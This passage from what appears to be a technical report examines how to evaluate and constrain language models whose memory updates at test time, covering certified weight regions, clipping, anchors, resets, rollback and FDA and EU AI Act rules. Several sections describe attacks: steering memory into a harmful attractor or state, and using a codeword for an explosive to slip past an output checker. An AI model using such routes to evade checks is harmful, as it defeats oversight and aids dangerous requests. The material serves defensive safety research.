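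The interval between measurements matters too. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) identify a "stability gap", a temporary loss of earlier abilities that evaluators miss if they test a network only after it has finished each new task. A model could temporarily lose its ability to refuse in a similar way. If a harmful state lasts for 500 tokens and evaluators measure every 10,000, they have only a 5% chance of catching it.

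The sandbox records would also serve as training data for predictive monitors. Each example would pair a system's current state and next inputs with the behaviour that evaluators later measured. The monitor would learn to predict that behaviour from the state and inputs, estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, and flag trajectories that are becoming hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model by Bigelow and colleagues that already predicts one kind of learning, the change in a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulates in its prompt.

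Because the update rule is fixed, evaluators who know what a TTT system will read next can forecast the result by running a copy of the system on that text. A separate monitor is useful mainly when nobody knows the next inputs, or when running a copy on every plausible continuation would take too much compute.

Existing benchmarks for learning over a series of tasks were not designed to test safety. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa (2026) presents in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, measures whether agents improve with experience. In one task, an agent repeatedly queries an unfamiliar database and has to adapt when the database's structure changes. Evaluators could use such sequences in a sandbox, but they would have to add the safety measurements.

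### Sensitivity and multiple attractors

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to this programme. The first is chaos, the extreme sensitivity to small differences that the number-doubling rule illustrated earlier. More precise measurement helps only a little. If a difference between two memory states grows by 1% per token, measuring the state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 690 tokens. Randomness does not remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

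The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states or patterns of behaviour that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. The one-number memory from the section on proofs moves 1% of the way towards an input that the system itself chooses, and it has attractors at 1 and −1. If all the sandbox trajectories start above zero, evaluators will see thousands of them settle near 1 and find no sign of the attractor at −1.

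An attacker could still drive the memory to −1. Suppose the memory has risen to 0.9 and the attacker can force the input to be −1. After 64 such inputs, the memory falls just below zero. The attacker can then stop, because the system's own choices take the memory the rest of the way to −1 and keep it there. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise warn that harmful behaviour in learning systems generally may persist long after the inputs that caused it.

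Both obstacles are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two trajectories that start close together and diverge are evidence of sensitivity, and a single trajectory that settles somewhere new reveals another attractor. To rule both out, evaluators would need a guarantee about every state. The unexplored states hypothesis makes this a practical concern, since models that worked well in familiar states failed in states that only longer texts produced.

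### Replies to critics

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond to the objection that developers already study how models might change, by fine-tuning them and trying to provoke bad behaviour before release. They reply that current practice ignores information about how a particular system will be used. This reply is strong for persistent memory, where each customer's system develops differently, but weaker for reset memory, because attacks that use long conversations already produce the relevant kind of trajectories.

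Researchers on online learning have long tested changing systems by repeating a full set of tests after every learning step. That works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose one that learns separately from each user. With a million users, 100 sessions each and 200 test questions after every session, evaluators would have to check 20 billion answers.

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters on a model's output to remain useful against clearly harmful text, but not to be sufficient, because they will miss some new capabilities or detect them too late. They also address the objection that users can build new agents around a model, so nobody can test them all before release. They reply that these agents also learn from experience, and that testing them includes evaluating trajectories.

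The most serious objection is that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and argue that only experiments on existing systems can settle the question. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post by researchers at Aether, recommends Pacchiardi and colleagues' programme but leaves open whether evaluators can get around the two obstacles.

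For a single TTT layer, a contraction proof rules out both chaos and multiple attractors under a given series of inputs. It does not rule them out when the system's outputs affect its later inputs, as the one-number memory shows. Evaluators therefore still need to test a layer proved contractive in sandboxes with realistic users and the model's own generated text.

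## Limiting the states instead of trusting the rule

Sandbox tests can show which states a memory usually reaches, but they can't rule out inputs that lead to a harmful one. A developer can address this by restricting the memory to a region of states that evaluators have certified. Whenever an update would take the memory outside that region, software moves it back. Evaluators don't need to know which states inputs can produce, because every state in the region has the certified property.

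### A region in which every setting is safe

*Provably Safe Model Updates* describes a way to find such a region, called a locally invariant domain, for the weights of a neural network. The domain is a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one, and every setting in it keeps the average of a chosen score within a limit δ. In the paper's experiments, the score is the error rate on a task the network has already learned. For example, if a network reads handwritten digits, the domain might contain only settings that keep its error rate at or below 10% on the digits it learned first.

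The current setting alone is such a domain if it meets the limit, but a network confined to it could not learn. The researchers therefore look for the largest domain. Searching all possible shapes would be intractable, so they consider only simple ones. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own lowest and highest value.

For example, suppose a memory holds two numbers, s = (s₁, s₂), and its answer to the query (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. Suppose also that this answer pushes the model towards complying with a harmful request, so evaluators want it never to exceed 0.5. If both numbers stay between −r and r, the largest possible answer is 0.6r + 0.8r = 1.4r, so r can be at most about 0.357. Every memory state within those bounds meets the limit, whatever text produced it.

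The box also excludes many harmless states. For example, the state (0.5, −0.2) lies outside it but returns only 0.14. A zonotope, a shape like a box that can have slanted edges, would exclude fewer of them. It could extend a long way along (0.8, −0.6), because that direction is at right angles to the query and moving along it doesn't change the answer. The paper's framework allows zonotopes, but its experiments use boxes.

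A network with several layers has no simple formula like 1.4r, so the researchers use interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each weight and works out a range for every number the network computes, one layer at a time. Each range always contains the true one, but it can be too wide. Suppose a weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the network computes w and −w separately and then adds them. The sum is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't track that both numbers came from the same weight. These overestimates grow with the network's depth and width, and the researchers warn that the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen as a result.

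One interval calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. The search for a large box repeats this calculation many times, widening the box while adjusting a penalty for breaking the limit. The search uses a smoothed version of accuracy because ordinary accuracy changes in jumps and cannot guide it. A final calculation finds the worst true accuracy that the box allows.

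Evaluators have only a sample of test examples, so they also need a margin. For a score between 0 and 1, N examples and an accepted chance β of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a worst-case rate of at most 8.8% on the sample. The evaluators must draw the examples independently and must not have used them to choose the box.

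### Moving every update back into the region

Once the box exists, any training method can propose new weights. The software then projects them onto the box by replacing any value outside its permitted range with the nearest permitted one. In the two-number example, proposed weights of (0.5, −0.2) become (0.357, −0.2).

The guarantee does not depend on the data or algorithm behind the update, because it concerns only where the weights end up. For a TTT layer, this makes the guarantee more robust than a certificate for the update rule. An operator could change the step size or chunk size without losing it. But changing the slow weights that read the memory would invalidate it, because the same memory state could then lead to different behaviour.

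To protect several properties, evaluators can compute a box for each and keep the weights in the overlap. Adding a property can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. Evaluators who still have data for every property can instead search for one box that satisfies all of them, which often gives a larger box than the overlap.

Before any of this begins, evaluators must turn the property into a score with fixed upper and lower bounds, choose δ, and obtain examples from the distribution they care about. The network must also already meet the limit. A property like "makes at most 10% errors on these digits" is easy to turn into such a score, but "never helps with a crime" is not.

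### Results on small networks

The researchers tested the method on image and text classifiers, and the part they certified was small in every case. For handwritten digits, they split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. The network had two convolutional layers, with about 1,800 weights in total, and one further layer. For photographs, they used ResNet18, a much larger network, but certified and updated only its final part. For hate speech and sentiment, they trained a single linear layer on the outputs of frozen language models from companies such as OpenAI and Voyage.

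According to *Provably Safe Model Updates*, the method generally performed about as well as standard ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. It also gave useful lower limits on accuracy on the original task. In one of the photograph tests, however, the guaranteed accuracy was below what the standard methods achieved in practice.

Another experiment shows how much the shape of the region matters. The network learned one pair of digits and then had to learn a second while its weights stayed inside a box. With an ordinary box, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. The researchers then held some of the weights fixed and searched for a box over the rest. They used a small preview of the second task's data to identify the weights it would need.

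| Share of weights held fixed | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 82.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 7% |

These are averages over 15 runs, which varied widely. Fixing more weights helped at first, probably because the box could be wider for the weights that mattered. When the researchers fixed 95% of the weights, too few remained for learning. Without the preview, the best average was 39%. A developer can therefore allow much more learning within the same guarantee, but only with some idea of what the system will need to learn, which is hard to know for a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

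### Whether a check at every token is feasible

For a TTT layer, evaluators would compute a region of allowed fast weights once, before release, and the software would move the memory back into that region if an update took it outside. If the region is a box, each number has a lower and an upper limit, so the check takes two comparisons per number. Kimi K3 has about 108 million numbers in its memory, so each token would need about 216 million comparisons. The model already reads and rewrites all those numbers at each token, so the extra work is practical during text generation.

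Clipping is harder to apply while the model reads a long prompt. Layers such as DeltaNet can process many tokens in parallel because each update is a linear function of the memory. Clipping is not linear, so clipping at every token would force the layer to process tokens one at a time. A developer could clip once per chunk, but would then have to prevent the network from reading the memory before the clip. The problem is minor for TTT-E2E, which updates only about once every 1,000 tokens.

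Computing a new region or repeating the behavioural tests at every token would not be feasible. In the digit experiment, computing the region took 12.9 seconds on average. At that rate, doing it for each of 32,000 tokens would take almost five days, even for that tiny network. Asking 200 test questions with 100-token answers would mean generating 20,000 tokens for every token of the conversation. Certifying a region in advance avoids this repeated work.

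The main difficulty is finding a useful region for a large language model. The model's memory affects the output through dozens of layers, and the interval method's overestimates grow at each one. Ordinary attention layers also keep a record of the text, and this record can influence behaviour even though it lies outside the box.

The guarantee also has a serious limitation. It holds for every history, but only as an average over a fixed distribution of questions. A region that limits harmful answers to 1% on average could contain a memory state in which the model always answers one rare harmful question. An attacker could produce that state and then ask that question.

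The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a simpler measure, a drift bound. The deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and exceeding it would trigger a new evaluation. Without a proof about the region, though, a small distance may not rule out a large change in behavior. In the two example networks from the section on tests, the answer to a harmful request is the last weight times 1 in the first network and times 10 in the second. An answer above 1 means compliance. If that weight can move by at most 0.15 from zero, the first network's answer stays at or below 0.15, but the second's can reach 1.5.

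### Forced forgetting

Capping the forgetting gate below 1 is a simpler way to limit the memory, because the update itself then keeps the memory small without clipping. With a retention of at most 0.99, keys of length 1 and values no larger than 1, the delta rule's memory stays below 7.09. If the values are no larger than 0.05, the limit falls to about 0.354, so the memory always stays inside the ±0.357 box from the example above.

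In this case, a proof about the rule shows that the memory stays in a region, and a certificate shows that every state in that region meets the limit. Together they show that every state the memory reaches meets the limit, which the rule alone could not guarantee. For a full-size model, someone would still have to certify a region at least as large as the proved bound.

The drawback, as before, is that the definition of "Supplier" would fade long before the model reached page 40 of the contract. Reducing the values also makes the memory's outputs weaker, so the rest of the network has to detect smaller differences.

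### An anchor to earlier weights

A developer can also pull the fast weights back towards a reference setting, called an anchor. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, add an anchor to a LaCT model that reads video frames and predicts how the scene looks from other viewpoints and at other times. They wanted to stop the memory from drifting and overfitting, not to certify it. After each chunk, the layer takes its usual learning step and then changes each weight θ as follows:

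θ becomes θ − λF(θ − θ*)

Here θ* is the anchor, λ is the overall strength of the pull, and F is an estimate of the weight's importance. The layer calculates F from the size of the weight's recent changes.

Ma and colleagues compared three anchors in models that process the frames in four chunks. A higher PSNR means more accurate images.

| Anchor | Training error (× 1,000) | PSNR on test scenes |
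|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 26.91 |
| The weights at the start of the current chunk | 1.71 | 26.96 |
| The starting weights, never changed | 3.00 | 28.35 |
| A running average of past weights | 2.28 | 29.92 |

The model with a fixed anchor fitted its training scenes worst, as expected when learning is limited, but it did better on new scenes than the model without an anchor, which had overfitted. Limiting the memory can therefore improve performance on new scenes. The running average worked best.

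The running average gives an evaluator almost no protection. Suppose each chunk pushes one weight by 0.01 in the same direction, F equals the size of that push, and λ is 0.5, the value that Ma and colleagues used. With a fixed anchor, the pull balances the push once the weight is about 2 away from the anchor. But a running average in which the newest value counts for half follows the drift, so after 1,000 chunks the weight has moved about 9.9, compared with 10 if there were no anchor.

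Even the fixed anchor depends on how the layer estimates importance. In one version, F is the square of recent changes. A steady push of 0.01 then meets so little resistance that the weight settles about 200 away from the anchor, while a push of 0.1 moves it only about 20. A patient attacker could therefore move the weight further with small steps than with large ones. This calculation leaves out LaCT's rescaling of its weights after each update, which limits their size but not the direction in which they drift.

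An operator can't simply add such limits to a trained model. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with one large chunk and ran it with four chunks and the running-average anchor, its PSNR was only 21.99. The slow weights have to adapt to the limits during outer-loop training, so evaluators should test the model with the limits already in place.

### Resets and caps on session length

Resetting the memory between sessions is a much firmer limit than an anchor. Every session starts from the state that evaluators tested, so a harmful state can't outlast the session that produced it. But the reset also erases everything the system learned, so a coding assistant would have to relearn a team's conventions every session.

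A reset works only if it clears everything that inputs can change. In Titans, this includes the momentum as well as the fast weights. If the system also writes notes to a file and reads them the next day, the notes can carry over what the reset removed, although in a form that people can inspect.

Sessions that run at the same time can also affect each other. Ma and colleagues' model averages or accumulates the updates from all the inputs in a batch. Processing 16 inputs together hardly changed the quality of the images, but the team still used a batch size of one in later experiments. In a chatbot that worked this way, a malicious user could influence a stranger's session even with a reset after every conversation. To prevent this, each session would need its own copy of the fast weights, as in Kimi K3.

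A cap on session length limits how far the memory can move before the next reset. If evaluators have tested the system on texts of 32,000 tokens, a cap at that length also prevents failures that appear only in longer sessions.

But a cap at 16,000 tokens would put pages 2 and 40 of the contract in different sessions, because about 19,000 tokens separate them. The user could paste the definition into the second session, but would have to know the model needed it.

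Caps do much less against deliberate steering. In an earlier example, an attacker needed only about 200 tokens to move a small memory to a chosen state, and any cap short enough to prevent this would make the memory nearly useless. Caps work best against slow drift and untested lengths, so a developer would need another defence against attackers.

### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier memory state after something has gone wrong. It can stop a bad state from persisting, but it doesn't prevent harm, and it can't recall an email the system has already sent.

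Nobody can run K3's updates backwards, so an operator would have to save copies of the memory to undo them. At 16 bits per number, one copy takes about 216 megabytes. Saving one every 1,000 tokens through a text of 128,000 tokens would take about 28 gigabytes for each user. Saving fewer copies would take less space, but each rollback would lose more useful learning. If a harmful document arrives at token 40,000 and someone notices at token 100,000, the operator has to discard what the memory learned from at least 60,000 tokens.

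A fixed update rule allows a method that needs less storage. The same starting state and inputs always produce the same memory, provided the software rounds numbers the same way each time. The operator can therefore save the text, which takes well under a megabyte, and rebuild any state by rerunning the model on it. The operator could also delete the harmful document from the saved text and replay the rest. The new memory would then contain nothing the model learned directly from that document.

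This is an advantage over CodeBot, whose developers would have to find the harmful pattern in its weights and remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends keeping detailed logs of what a model learned during deployment, so that people can later analyse how its behaviour changed. For a TTT layer, a log of the inputs is enough to reconstruct every change. But those inputs include the model's own replies, and any it wrote after reading the document may repeat what the document said. With persistent memory, the operator would also have to keep users' conversations for as long as the memory lasts, which would considerably reduce their privacy.

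### Keeping safety behaviour in fixed parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes compartmentalisation, separating the parts of a model that encode safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Fixing the slow weights does not achieve this on its own. In the earlier example, the refusal feature needed an input above 1, and the memory reduced that input from 1.2 to 0.8.

The developer could limit the memory's contribution to the feature to less than 0.2 in either direction, which would preserve the refusal in this example. The developer could also remove the part of the memory's output that lies along the feature's direction. If the output has 4,096 dimensions, this removes only one. However, it prevents only the direct effect, because the layers in between can still combine the remaining components and change the feature's input.

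A separate frozen model that reads each reply before the user sees it would be harder to influence, because the memory can affect it only through the text. It would also have less context. Suppose a user tells the main model early in a session that "tulip" will stand for a certain explosive, then asks much later how to grow tulips indoors. A checker that sees only the latest question and reply may not flag the reply. Having it read the whole conversation would take more compute, and the conversation could then mislead the checker as well.

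### How limits reduce learning

A smaller region can still store almost as much information. If each number in a memory takes evenly spaced values, halving the region's width in every dimension removes only one bit per number. A 64-by-64 memory with 16-bit numbers would lose 4,096 of its 65,536 bits.

A stored fact is useful only if it changes the output, so when the box is smaller, the rest of the network has to respond to smaller differences between states. If the network magnifies those differences, it also magnifies the effect of harmful states, and the evaluator then has to shrink the box again to keep the same guarantee.

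The trade-off is mild when the system has to learn things unrelated to the protected behaviour. In the two-number example, a limit on the answer to one query leaves the memory free to change at right angles to that query. But if the limit must hold for queries of length 1 in every direction, the memory can have a size of at most 0.5, which limits the useful answers to those queries to 0.5 as well.

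In general-purpose systems, what users want to teach often overlaps with what must not change. A security researcher who explains a vulnerability to CodeBot wants it to remember the details, but an attacker could use the same details. A limit strict enough to prevent that misuse would also prevent the legitimate learning, so the developer would have to decide how much legitimate learning to give up.

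### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar choice, because a device that improves after approval is no longer quite the one they reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain:

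- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new marketing submission for each. For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray classifier on images from new scanners, require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in a separate set of images, and assess what would happen if the new version did worse for some patients.

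In *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, Yoo (2025) dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025 and says the testing protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

Certifying a learning rule alone would not be enough for the FDA, which also expects limits on what may change and checks on the results. A law firm's article in the National Law Review says that the FDA will review the algorithms that guide a device's self-modification, because reviewing each modification as it occurs would be impossible. The article also lists a description of specific modifications and a protocol for validating them. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, adds that a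 predetermined change control plan should specify the device's characteristics and performance, which the manufacturer verifies under the protocol. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

A device that updates its memory at every token could hardly validate each update before using it. A manufacturer might instead describe a region of memory states as the planned modification, validate the whole region before release and keep the memory inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* mentions such regulations as a possible use for its method, since they require evidence of safety before an update.

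### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as certain systems used in employment or education. The provider, or in some cases an outside body, checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment (European Commission, *Article 43*).

The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system "and its performance" do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

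The changes a fixed update rule makes depend on inputs that nobody knows at the time of the assessment. A provider might still argue that the rule determines every later change in advance, but this legal argument has the same weakness as the argument for certifying the rule. Article 43(4) also mentions performance, so the more natural reading is that the provider has to say how the system's performance may change. The Article is less specific than the FDA's guidance, since it doesn't prescribe a region, a numerical limit or a test after each update. But a provider would probably need something like these to show that the system will still meet the Act's requirements after it has learned.

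The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act this year. It replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but left the exception in paragraph 4 unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

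The EU's position on medical devices is less settled. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the assessment requirements of the AI Act and the medical device rules apply to devices that continue to learn.

### Whether a memory erased after each session is a change

Neither the FDA's summary of its guidance nor Article 43(4) mentions a memory that lasts for a single session. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a TTT layer arguably does this whenever it processes a document. Under that interpretation, every session would contain thousands of changes.

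The opposite reading, that updates within a session are not modifications, seems more plausible. A modification normally leaves a product different from the one the regulator assessed, but after a reset the system is exactly as it was. On this reading, the updates are part of how the assessed product works, like a chatbot's use of the conversation so far. The provider would then need no exception for them, but would have to show in the original assessment that the system meets the requirements throughout a session, including after long or unusual texts.

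Persistent memory fits the idea of a change much better, because the next user or session starts with a system that differs from the assessed one. A provider that switched to persistent memory might need a new assessment if the original didn't cover it, even if the slow weights and update rule stayed the same.
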